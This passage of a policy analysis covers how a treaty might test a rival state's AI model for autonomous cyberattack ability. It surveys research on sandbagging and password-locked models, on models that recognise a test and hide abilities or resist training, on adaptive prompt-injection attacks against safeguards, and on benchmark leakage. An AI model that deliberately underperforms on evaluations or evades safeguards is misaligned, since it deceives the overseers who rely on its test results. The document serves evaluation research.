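METR's guidelines also suggest how a frozen protocol could score a model lower than necessary. They separate real limits on ability from *spurious* failures, which a tester can fix easily, such as a refusal, a badly formatted prompt, or a model that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. METR tells testers to repair these during the test or count the run as a success, a scheme it describes as informed guesswork. Under A and B's protocol, the operator may repair a broken machine and send one extra prompt after a refusal,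 but must count all other spurious failures as failures.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

Measuring the gap directly requires knowing what the model can really do. To have a known ability to test for, researchers have hidden one in a model themselves and then checked which methods recover it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do. Anyone can then try to reach that score without the password, and the amount by which a method falls short is its elicitation gap.

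Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because each one carries little information. Training on one kind of problem often recovered hidden performance on other kinds too.

The quality of the examples mattered much more than the number. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the password score no matter how many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and software rewards good answers, could often make up for poor examples if they weren't too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trust fine-tuning for current models but warn that it may fail when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples.

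In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a contest to detect *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test, and gave some of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how they had been trained.

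In 160 hours of work without permission to fine-tune, the blue team judged only one of the five models correctly. Prompting misled the team, as one sandbagger, Cedar, gained less from its prompts than two honest models did. The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct worked example of the test task recovered everything Cedar was hiding. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered nothing, because the sandbaggers were giving wrong answers rather than refusing.

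The other sandbagger, Oak, hid its ability only on a set of hacking puzzles. Because it hid so selectively, fine-tuning it on other subjects didn't help much, and the blue team ran out of time to set up fine-tuning for tasks that use tools. Later analysis showed that one example from the right task would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. A protocol that fixed the wrong kind of fine-tuning in advance would have missed that gain.

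Oak's result gives some support to B's complaint that A taught the model to attack. The password raised Oak's score on the puzzles by only 13 points, so fine-tuning added much more than the red team had hidden. Honest models sometimes gained too, by 10 points in one case. A jump after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that B rigged the model. But B's complaint still isn't an adequate defense, because its cyber command could do the same training.

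People who hold a model's weights can do more than fine-tune it. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four open models to answer 400 questions honestly and then to answer the same questions badly. They recorded the activity of each model's *attention heads*, the small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Groups of heads that were closely linked in the honest runs were less closely linked when the model was told to answer badly.

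The researchers then switched off the heads whose links had weakened most. In all four models, this recovered more of the suppressed ability than switching off random heads did, and honest performance fell by at most 1.25 points. The technique needs recordings of the same model trying and not trying, which a foreign tester may not be able to get. But Niyigaba and colleagues published it in November 2026, so if A and B had signed a protocol in October, it couldn't have included the technique.

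### What attacks on safeguards add

The largest gaps between fixed and adaptive testing come from research on safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or obeying instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power, and the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

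Other researchers have found smaller gaps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive one on two small models. The adaptive attack's success rate was 15.8 percentage points higher on average. That figure may overstate the gap, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 cases they had picked as vulnerable.

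In some tests, the fixed attack succeeds more often than the adaptive one. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker six rounds to improve on existing attacks against ten defences and five models. This raised the success rate against a filter called PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from zero to 28 per cent. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, however, the fixed attack succeeded 50.4 per cent of the time and the adaptive one 34.7 per cent. With a weak defence, the figures were 54.5 and 36.2 per cent.

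In this apparent counterexample to the lower-bound argument, the third premise was false because the adaptive attacker could not use the fixed methods. Ma and colleagues had barred it from reusing any of the attacks it started with so that they could measure what new attacks add. As they point out, a real attacker could use whichever attack worked better. For A, the lesson is that an adaptive team should run the frozen protocol first, since sophisticated new methods can do worse than simple old ones.

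Both kinds of attack had almost the same success rate against one defence, CaMeL, succeeding less than 2 per cent of the time on all five models. CaMeL restricts what the system can do with text from strangers instead of trying to recognise malicious messages. So the gap can be close to zero for safeguards too, although CaMeL made the models considerably worse at their ordinary work.

The success rates that Nasr and colleagues report are for attacks on safeguards, so A and B can't use them to measure the elicitation gap for capability. An attack on a safeguard succeeds when it gets round a barrier, and the model behind the barrier can already do what the attacker wants. To take over a network, the model itself must have the skill. A 90 per cent success rate against safeguards therefore doesn't show that a model that has taken over two networks could really take over nine, and Nasr and colleagues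 don't claim that it does.

Their results do matter for the test if B insists on supplying the model with its safeguards switched on, because the score then depends on how well the agreed prompts get past the model's refusals. A should ask for the model without safeguards.

### An unguarded model and the right to train it

If A gets an unguarded model and the right to fine-tune it, the gap may be small even with fixed methods. Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only one good example, and Taylor and colleagues recovered everything Cedar was hiding. One writer in the LessWrong thread *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out most of the abilities that are easy to reach.

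This objection is serious, and probably correct for some red lines. If a model has the ability to do a task, good examples of the task exist, and more computing power doesn't help, a fixed protocol with fine-tuning should come close to measuring the model's true ability.

There are several reasons to doubt it for autonomous cyberattack. The experiments used abilities that researchers had hidden on purpose, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises in other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues add that testers can't use fine-tuning to measure how much a model would gain from better tools, a better scaffold or a very large training run. The LessWrong writer's guess covers only tasks like those the developer trained on, at the budgets used in that training, so it doesn't apply to AISI's results with larger budgets.

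A model might also resist the training. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model that recognises such a test could avoid showing the ability. The same paper says that if a dangerous ability fails to appear even after this kind of training, developers can make a stronger case that the model is safe. Both points seem right, but a low score still would not prove that the model lacks the ability.

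The examples themselves may be the biggest difficulty, because A kept its best break-in records out of Annex D. A and B could raise the token limit from 5 million to 50 million now without revealing any secrets, and they should, because the extra computing would close part of the gap. To close the rest with fine-tuning, A would probably have to put those records in the annex, where B could read them.

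## How the gap grows after the protocol is frozen

Even if A put its best break-in records in the annex, the gap wouldn't stay closed. Suppose the two sides sign the protocol in December 2026 and don't change it until December 2028. In those two years people will invent methods that aren't in it, so the protocol will age. B will also have two years to prepare its models for a test it knows in full. The protocol will age even if B is honest, and B can start preparing on the day of signing. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other.

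### New methods for an old model

The weights of a released model stay the same, but people get better at using them. GPT-4 is a well-documented case. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a test in which models fix real faults in open-source software, and GPT-4 solved 1.7 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on an easier subset, SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 solved 2.7 per cent with an early scaffold built around looking up relevant files, and 28.3 per cent with a later scaffold called CodeR. *CodeR* (June 2024) describes several AI agents that follow a preset plan and submit one answer per fault.

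Within about eight months of the test's publication, better software around GPT-4 had multiplied its score by ten. A and B shouldn't expect so large a gain, because the early scaffold was crude and their own scaffold already feeds back the output of every command. OpenAI concluded that developers need to keep repeating their tests, even after training ends, because outsiders keep improving the scaffolds.

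Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had to do this with the successor to that test. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the institute upgraded its scaffold, test machines and token limits on 12 February 2026 and reran key models. Their scores rose significantly, and Epoch's default chart now leaves out the older results.

Newer models can also make these improvements. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models build scaffolds for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. Each builder saw 5 per cent of the questions from four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and could keep revising its scaffold. The best scaffold raised the small model's average score from 49 to 91 per cent.

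Part of that gain wouldn't carry over to other tasks. On one of the four tests the builders found rules that gave away the answers, and much of the overall improvement came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code. The improvement from code still matters to A, even if the small model itself arguably got no better, because A is worried about what B's cyber command could do with the model, and the command can also write code.

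B could fairly argue that nobody will use the model A tested in 2026 if much better ones are in use by 2028. But if the better models fail the test and B keeps its word, the strongest model B's officers can use for an attack will be an old one that passed, and they will have two more years of methods to apply to it. If B has published the old model's weights, nobody can take them back.

### A protocol frozen for two years

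An invented example shows how fast this could matter. Take again a model with a 0.5 per cent chance of taking over a practice network on each attempt, and suppose better methods double that chance every year. After $t$ years, an attacker who keeps up to date takes over a given network within fifty attempts with probability

$$1-(1-0.005\times 2^{t})^{50}.$$

The frozen protocol still uses the methods of 2026, so every year it gives the results in the first row below. With current methods the figures change quickly:

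| Date | Chance per attempt | Average networks taken over | Chance of staying under the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 0.5% | 2.2 | 61% |
| December 2027 | 1% | 3.9 | 18% |
| December 2028 | 2% | 6.4 | 0.6% |

By the end, the frozen test clears the model about three times in five, while an up-to-date test would almost never clear it. Even if methods raised the chance by only 20 per cent a year, the average would reach three networks after two years. The example ignores that improvement has to level off once methods have drawn out everything the model can do.

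The methods will also be some way behind on the day of signing. A and B mostly list what both already know, much of it from published research, which lags. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the models in thousands of academic evaluations with the best public model at the time of each test. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on Epoch's index of general ability, and the gap was widening by about 4 points a year. The study measured old models rather than old methods, but a prompt tuned on an old model may work poorly on a new one. Negotiation adds to the delay. The final verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force 16 years after the treaty was signed.

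### Old methods for a new model

In 2028 A will be testing models that didn't exist when the two sides wrote the annexes. New models come with some new methods built in, because developers train them to do things that once took a clever prompt. The prompts therefore go out of date more slowly, but this doesn't help with the token limit.

AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones newer models are just becoming able to do. Among models released over the past year, the time horizon for hacking tasks grew about 60 per cent faster when AISI estimated it at 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. Tokens also get cheaper, so a limit that looks generous in 2026 may be easy for an attacker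 to exceed in 2028.

Even the way the protocol divides its budget can go out of date. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. On all five tests, newer models tended to gain less from the split. On the twelve FrontierMath problems, three recent models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A and B's protocol allows 250 million tokens per network, divided into fifty attempts. Five attempts of 50 million tokens would use the same total and might get a 2028 model further.

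AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute holds one series of tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved a long task on every attempt that it had previously solved only on some. A fixed limit is useful for comparing models over time, but A and B have to decide whether a particular model is over the red line, and an attacker in 2028 has no reason to stick to a token budget from 2026.

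### Studying for the test

B can also widen the gap by training its model on the test. Most of the evidence on this comes from companies, which want high scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for leaked test questions in four Chinese base models, which have had bulk training but little refinement. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing past its answer.

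One of the models, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out the next questions in the same test, in order and with the right answers. It also copied a typing error. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 9 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first to last of the four. The DeepSeek model's average fell by 1.5 points.

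That correction is too harsh in one way, because a model could presumably have solved some of the memorised questions without having seen them. For example, it cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to below 4, which can't be its real ability. But the researchers counted only complete, near-verbatim matches, so they would have missed any question that leaked as a paraphrase.

Hidden scoring rules can leak as well. The same researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on tasks whose scoring rules were meant to be hidden from it. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden check used. During normal work, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Small changes to familiar programming tasks cut its success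 rate from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent, though some of the altered tasks may just be harder.

Careful design doesn't prevent this. OpenAI had 93 software developers vet SWE-bench Verified before publishing the test in August 2024, but stopped reporting scores on it eighteen months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that all three models it probed, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. It recommends that testers pay experts to write new tasks in private.

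B would use its copy of the protocol to make a strong model look weak, whereas companies' leaked questions make a weak model look strong. Studies of leaks show that training can make a model's score on particular questions a poor guide to its ability on similar ones, but they don't directly test whether training can hide a strong model's ability. Models can also learn to underperform when they recognise a test of a particular capability.

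### Suppressed or removed

Suppose B trains its model until it fails on all ten practice networks. If the training has removed the ability to attack, the model will also fail if it is given an eleventh network, a different scaffold, or a little fine-tuning. Teaching it to attack again would take about as much work as teaching a model that had never learned. If the training has only suppressed the ability, some other way of eliciting it will still work.

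*Exploration Hacking* proposes two signs that a model still has an ability: it succeeds when someone rewords the request, or it succeeds after a small change to its weights. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning on benign examples quickly restored abilities that the researchers had suppressed. A model could score zero on the ten networks because it lacks the ability or because the ability is suppressed, and A can't tell which from the agreed test alone.

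The gap can grow even if B doesn't intend to cheat, because the protocol lets B rehearse the test and fix a model that would fail. If B's engineers stop once the model passes the rehearsal, they will keep whatever change lowered the score. That change may only suppress the ability, since suppressing it is probably easier than removing it. The agreed fine-tuning on 200 break-in records gives A some protection, because it should undo the simpler kinds of suppression. But B has had those records and the training settings since the day of signing, so it can rehearse the fine-tuning too.

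### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen is an extreme example of a manufacturer building a product to a known test. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and a driver followed a published sequence of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using software that recognised the test from the car's steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls in full during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

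Engineers at West Virginia University had found the difference while working for a non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation. They drove three diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment on board and published the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, then recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It confessed only after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels.

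The European Union was already planning road tests, and from September 2017 it required them for new types of car. Under its Real Driving Emissions rules, portable equipment measures a car's emissions during 90 to 120 minutes of driving in town, in the country and on motorways. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the EU later cut that to about 1.4 times. The rules are public, including the permitted ranges of temperature and altitude, but traffic and weather differ on every trip, so software can't identify the test from a fixed sequence of speeds. The EU also kept a laboratory test, which lets regulators compare cars.

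A and B can copy only part of this. Regulators know what normal driving is, and a normal drive shows what a car emits. B's model might be used only to write memos and never come near the red line unless somebody pushed it there, so A can't expose the ability just by watching ordinary use. The West Virginia team didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars, whereas A can test an unreleased model only if B allows it. Researchers later found the code in the cars' software that recognised the test, but nobody can reliably find its equivalent by reading a model's weights. Cars also don't get dirtier because drivers invent new techniques, so road tests had to deal with preparation but hardly at all with ageing.

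### Tasks drawn at random

A can get closest to a road test with the arrangement modelled on Open Skies, which fixes the methods but draws the networks at random from a hidden pool. If the pool holds 300 networks and B has learned about 30 of them, a draw of ten will on average include one that is spoilt. This is the best answer to the worry that B will prepare for the test, and it works even though the methods are public.

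Fresh networks also help A detect preparation. A could mix networks that B has known for two years with new ones of similar difficulty. An honest model should do about equally well on both, so a model that fails only on the old ones is suspicious. But ten networks, five old and five new, are too few for this check. If an honest model has a 30 per cent chance of taking over each network, it will fail on all five old ones by chance 17 per cent of the time. With twenty old networks, that happens less than once in a thousand tests.

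The new networks have to be really new, because 300 variations on ten networks would protect A much less than 300 that its engineers had built separately. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and nobody could work out the correct one from the task itself. Singh trained two copies of a model, giving each the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Across two models and two kinds of programming, having seen the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Rewording the tasks barely reduced this advantage, and restructuring them still left 2.8 to 5.6 points. The altered tasks kept the same secret answers, so the result doesn't carry over to tasks written from scratch.

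A hidden pool also gets used up. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that anyone who tests a private model through its owner's interface shows the owner every question, and it proposes a secure enclave as the remedy. Without one, B can record all ten networks used in each test. At four tests a year with no network reused, the pool would last seven and a half years, though B would learn more about the style of A's networks with each test.

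Random drawing works less well if B has suppressed the model's ability across the whole subject, not just on the known networks. A model that underperforms on anything resembling a break-in will also underperform on a new network, and A would need fine-tuning to restore the ability.

The methods still become outdated just as quickly after a fresh draw, because the operator attacks the new networks with the prompts, scaffold and token limit of 2026. GPT-4's score rose from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent because of a better scaffold, not new tasks. A and B can add one only by revising the protocol on a schedule or by letting the tester use methods that aren't in it.

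## What adaptive red-teaming can and cannot show

In adaptive red-teaming, A's team can try a new idea, such as a better scaffold, as soon as someone thinks of it, without waiting for anyone to revise a protocol. This keeps the test up to date and makes it hard for B to rehearse. It also makes the score harder to interpret, because the score depends on what A's team thought of as well as on what B's model can do.

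### Try, look, change something, try again

The team tries a method, reads the record of what the model did, changes the method and tries again. Most of the benefit comes from reading the record. In A's first trial the model got into a few machines and then forgot what it had attempted, so the team built a scaffold that stored the passwords. An operator following a frozen protocol would have recorded a failure and moved on to the next network.

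A program, often another AI model, can run this cycle by itself, proposing variations on a method, scoring each one and building on the best. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses such a system to look for messages that *hijack* an AI agent, tricking it into obeying a stranger's instructions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. When CAISI's search program then tailored attacks to the model, it held out for more rounds than other open models but for fewer than American closed ones.

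Automated search needs little access. The program has to send many requests and see the replies, which an ordinary paid account may allow. But it also needs a score that can improve a little at a time. If B's model takes nothing over in any attempt, the program can't rank the attempts by how close they came unless somebody has written a finer scoring rule.

Human experts can often tell how close a system came to failing. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes two flaws in OpenAI's systems that the company's engineers thought useless to an attacker. Government researchers combined them with a known hijacking technique and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. Experts work best with more access than a paying customer gets. OpenAI gave the British testers unreleased versions of its safeguards and models without guardrails,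 and Anthropic concluded that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. Both companies, however, were working with friendly governments.

To fine-tune a model, the tester needs its weights or a host willing to train it on the tester's examples. When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone has this access. B hasn't published its weights, so A's team can fine-tune only what B allows, on B's computers.

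### One success outweighs many failures

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their tests included The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. That one success is enough to show that the model can complete this attack.

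The institutes could easily have missed this. If Kimi K3 completes the attack one time in ten, there is about a 35 per cent chance that ten attempts will all fail. An equally careful team with the same model and budget could have reported that the model never completed the attack.

Even the success shows only that the model can do the task in the test. UK AISI and CAISI point out that the simulated network had no active defenders, that the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, and that the designers had deliberately left a way through. The designers also gave the model its first foothold inside the network. A and B's red line is about breaking into a *defended* network, so one such run wouldn't prove that a model had crossed it. A success can also be spurious, for example if the model exploits a mistake in the simulated network that no real network would have.

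Failures are evidence too, but their weight depends on how good the team is. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B's model is over the red line. Let $p$ be that starting probability and $d$ the chance that A's team would find the ability if it were there. If the team fails, and false alarms never happen, the probability that the model is over the line becomes

$$\frac{(1-d)\,p}{(1-d)\,p+(1-p)}.$$

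If a team that would find the ability nine times out of ten fails to find it, the probability that the model has it falls from 50 per cent to 9. If the team would find it only four times out of ten, the probability falls to 38. A success by this weaker team is much stronger evidence than its failure. If the team raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, a success raises the probability from 50 per cent to 89.

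Nobody knows $d$ for a real team and a real model. A could estimate it at home by hiding abilities in open models, as researchers have done using passwords, and counting how many its team finds. The estimate would probably be too high, because planted abilities may be easier to find, but it would be better than relying on A's own opinion of its team.

### When to stop

The team can stop early if it succeeds. Once B's model has taken over three networks and A has ruled out a fluke in the test, further work can't bring the score back below the trigger.

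If the testers don't succeed, the result can only be judged against some limit on effort. Given unlimited attempts, a program typing random commands would eventually break into something, so every model would fail. A and B have to decide how much effort the red line should cover, such as six months' work by a skilled team. A's visitors get perhaps two weeks, so they have to judge what the other five and a half months would have added.

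Teams are tempted to stop when progress stalls, as A's might have done at two networks if nobody had suggested fine-tuning. Twenty failed ideas in a row are still compatible (at the usual 95 per cent level) with a chance as high as 14 per cent that each new idea will work. The ideas also aren't independent, because the same people had all of them. A second team starting from scratch would probably learn more than the first team would in an extra week.

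A's report should therefore describe the effort behind the score, including the hours, tokens and number of methods tried. It should also plot the best score against effort, because a score still rising on the last day should be read differently from one that had been flat for a week. CAISI does something like this for its automated attacks on GLM-5.2. It plots the success rate after each candidate attack and shows the median and spread of five separate searches, since a single search might succeed by luck.

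Skill is much harder to report. "Ten people for two weeks" could mean ten recent graduates or the ten best intruders in A's intelligence service, and A won't disclose their qualifications. Hours are a poor substitute for this information, since Taylor and colleagues' blue team spent 160 hours and still misjudged most of the models.

### Why honest testers disagree

Small choices in how a test is set up can change the result. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on school maths competitions using a short instruction from the developer about how to lay out an answer. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. CAISI's scores on one well-known programming test also tend to be lower than other testers' scores. CAISI attributes this to differences in instructions, scaffolds and token budgets.

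The choice of tasks can matter more. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published results that put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests and found the model closer to an American one that was eight months old. This gap could have arisen without either side cheating. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test that both had used, and most of the disagreement came from tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including two with unpublished questions. CAISI had also committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look bad.

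Those tests were mostly fixed, and adaptive results should vary even more. If A's team gets five networks out of B's model and a neutral team gets two, both may have reported accurately. The frozen protocol averages scores after a rerun, but that would be a mistake here because each score is a lower bound. The higher score is valid as long as the success was genuine.

This is awkward for a treaty between equals. Suppose that A's and B's models have exactly the same abilities but A has better hackers. A's team gets B's model to break into five networks, B's team gets A's model to break into two, and only B has to keep its model out of use. B would be punished for having weaker testers. Equal budgets wouldn't help, because A's team would still know more.

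### A claim the host can't rerun

B may not even accept that the five networks were compromised. B can check the result if the test took place on its own computers, because it has the logs and can repeat the run. But if A ran the model on A's machines or hid its methods, B has to rely on A's account of what happened.

Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, and CAISI disagree about how well the model performs. Z.ai placed it between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test of translating programs between programming languages. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, which prevents developers from training on it but also prevents Z.ai from checking the result. Z.ai can check much of CAISI's other work, because CAISI states its budgets and uses a publicly available scaffold.

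A treaty would change the incentives. Underrating Chinese models makes American companies look better, but an American agency enforcing a red line could hurt a rival by overrating them. The host has reason to be suspicious in either case. The criteria may also be secret. According to the Center for AI Safety, the White House has announced a framework for judging the capabilities of the most advanced models but isn't releasing it publicly.

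### Whose skill was it?

B's most serious objection is still that A taught its model to attack. A's scaffold might also contain so much expertise that any model could use it to attack. A can check both possibilities with *control runs*, which repeat the test with one component removed or replaced.

The most useful control is a reference model, an older open model that both sides agree is under the red line. A gives it the same scaffold, tools and training as B's model. The reference model has to be good enough to operate the scaffold, because a model that can't follow the instructions will score zero and the result will be uninformative. A also needs a run in which a fixed script, not a model, picks the next command.

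A further control replaces the break-in records with the same number of records of routine network maintenance. These give B's model practice with the tools and the format, and may wear down its refusals, without teaching it to attack. Suppose the results, with A's scaffold and fifty attempts per network throughout, look like this:

| What drives the scaffold | Fine-tuning | Networks taken over |
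|---|---|---|
| B's model | None | 2 |
| B's model | Maintenance records | 3 |
| B's model | Break-in records | 5 |
| Reference model | None | 0 |
| Reference model | Break-in records | 1 |
| Fixed script | Not applicable | 0 |

The script breaks into none of these networks, so the scaffold can't do it without a model. The reference model breaks into only one, so the break-in records aren't enough either, at least for a weaker model. B's model reaches the trigger of three after training on maintenance records alone, which would be embarrassing for B.

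There is no single way to divide the five networks between B's model and A's records, because part of the score comes from combining them. The records add one network to the reference model's score and three to B's. Switching from the reference model to B's adds two networks without the records and four with them.

The agreement can be limited to the narrower question of how much B's model would add for an attacker who already has methods like A's. In the table, that is four networks, the difference between the two models trained on break-ins. This seems to be the right figure if the feared attacker is B's cyber command. If the reference model had also taken over five networks, keeping B's model out of use would achieve little, because anyone could do the same with the older model.

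Some ingredients need their own control. If A's tools included a secret software flaw, A should rerun the test without it. If the score then drops from five to two, the result depends on something that B's cyber command may not have, and the test may overstate what the command could do. A fairer version would replace the secret flaw with one that both sides already know about. A should also repeat the test on networks that don't resemble the training records, in case those records contained the answers. A also needs a full record of what its staff typed during each run, because the red line covers only attacks with no human help.

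Ten networks are too few for most of these comparisons. The difference between two and three could easily be luck. Even five against one is not decisive, because if six takeovers fell at random among the twenty runs, B's model would get at least five of them about 7 per cent of the time. The same proportions on fifty networks, twenty-five against five, would be very unlikely to arise by luck.

CAISI's published comparisons work a little like this, since it gives several models the same scaffold. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available marks, Opus 4.8 earned 38 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent. The scaffold was much the same each time, so it can't account for the whole gap, though it may suit some models better than others. However, CAISI doesn't need to convince Z.ai.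 In a test between rivals, B would believe A's controls only if it could watch or repeat them, which would require seeing A's scaffold and records.

### Testing a rival's model without asking

The United States already tests Chinese models without any agreement, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best ones. CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance and security. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release (CAISI, 2025). It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026.

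CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, without sending any requests to Z.ai. Z.ai therefore had no prompts to record and learned only what CAISI decided to publish. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

This is the best position a tester can be in, but the published evaluations take only partial advantage of it. CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals removed, though anyone with the weights can remove them, so it describes its results on safeguards as a lower bound. It allowed about a million tokens per task for hacking puzzles, far below the levels at which the British institute found large gains. The evaluations are good evidence of what a Chinese model can do with modest help, but a failure in them is only weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

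The testing of Kimi K3 shows how losing this position limits testers. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model between its launch on 16 July and the planned release of its weights on 27 July. They say the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, so it has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

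Some in Washington want more thorough tests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with a classified annex, warned that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, proposes that the Energy Department set up a classified programme of adversarial testing for Chinese systems as part of the Genesis Mission, its project to apply AI to science. Remler counted only three American assessments of Chinese models published by June 2026, and wants the Commerce Department to publish one within 72 hours of each release. The assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days and that of Kimi K3 took seven.

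Remler also argues for judging what Chinese models can do in absolute terms instead of how far they trail American ones. An agreement with a red line needs an absolute measure too. A and B can't tell from "eight months behind" whether a model can take over a company network, and the phrase's meaning changes whenever the leading models improve.

Classified testers could use their best methods on downloaded weights without worrying that the developer was watching, so they would probably find more. But their findings would be nearly useless as proof in a dispute unless the government declassified them. This approach also depends on the rival publishing its models' weights, and a state that had built a model that crossed the red line would have a strong reason not to.

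### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Two American competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, have come closer to mutual testing by consent. In 2025 each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. They hoped to expose blind spots in each other's testing, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. The tests included checks for misaligned behaviour, made-up facts and resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals (OpenAI's summary, in PulseAugur's *OpenAI and Anthropic collaborate on AI safety evaluation of their models*).

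The exercise showed that fierce competitors can give each other access to their models and publish unflattering results. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models matched or beat Anthropic's on alignment tests, while OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, showed worrying behaviour. But the tests mostly measured how models tend to behave. Neither company was trying to find the most dangerous thing the other's models could do, and neither had to withdraw a model that failed.

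OpenAI and Anthropic later came close to a more formal deal, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported in September 2026. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier that year. Each would have accessed the other's models through the interface that paying customers use. The proposed deal excluded unreleased models, and each company promised not to keep the other's data.

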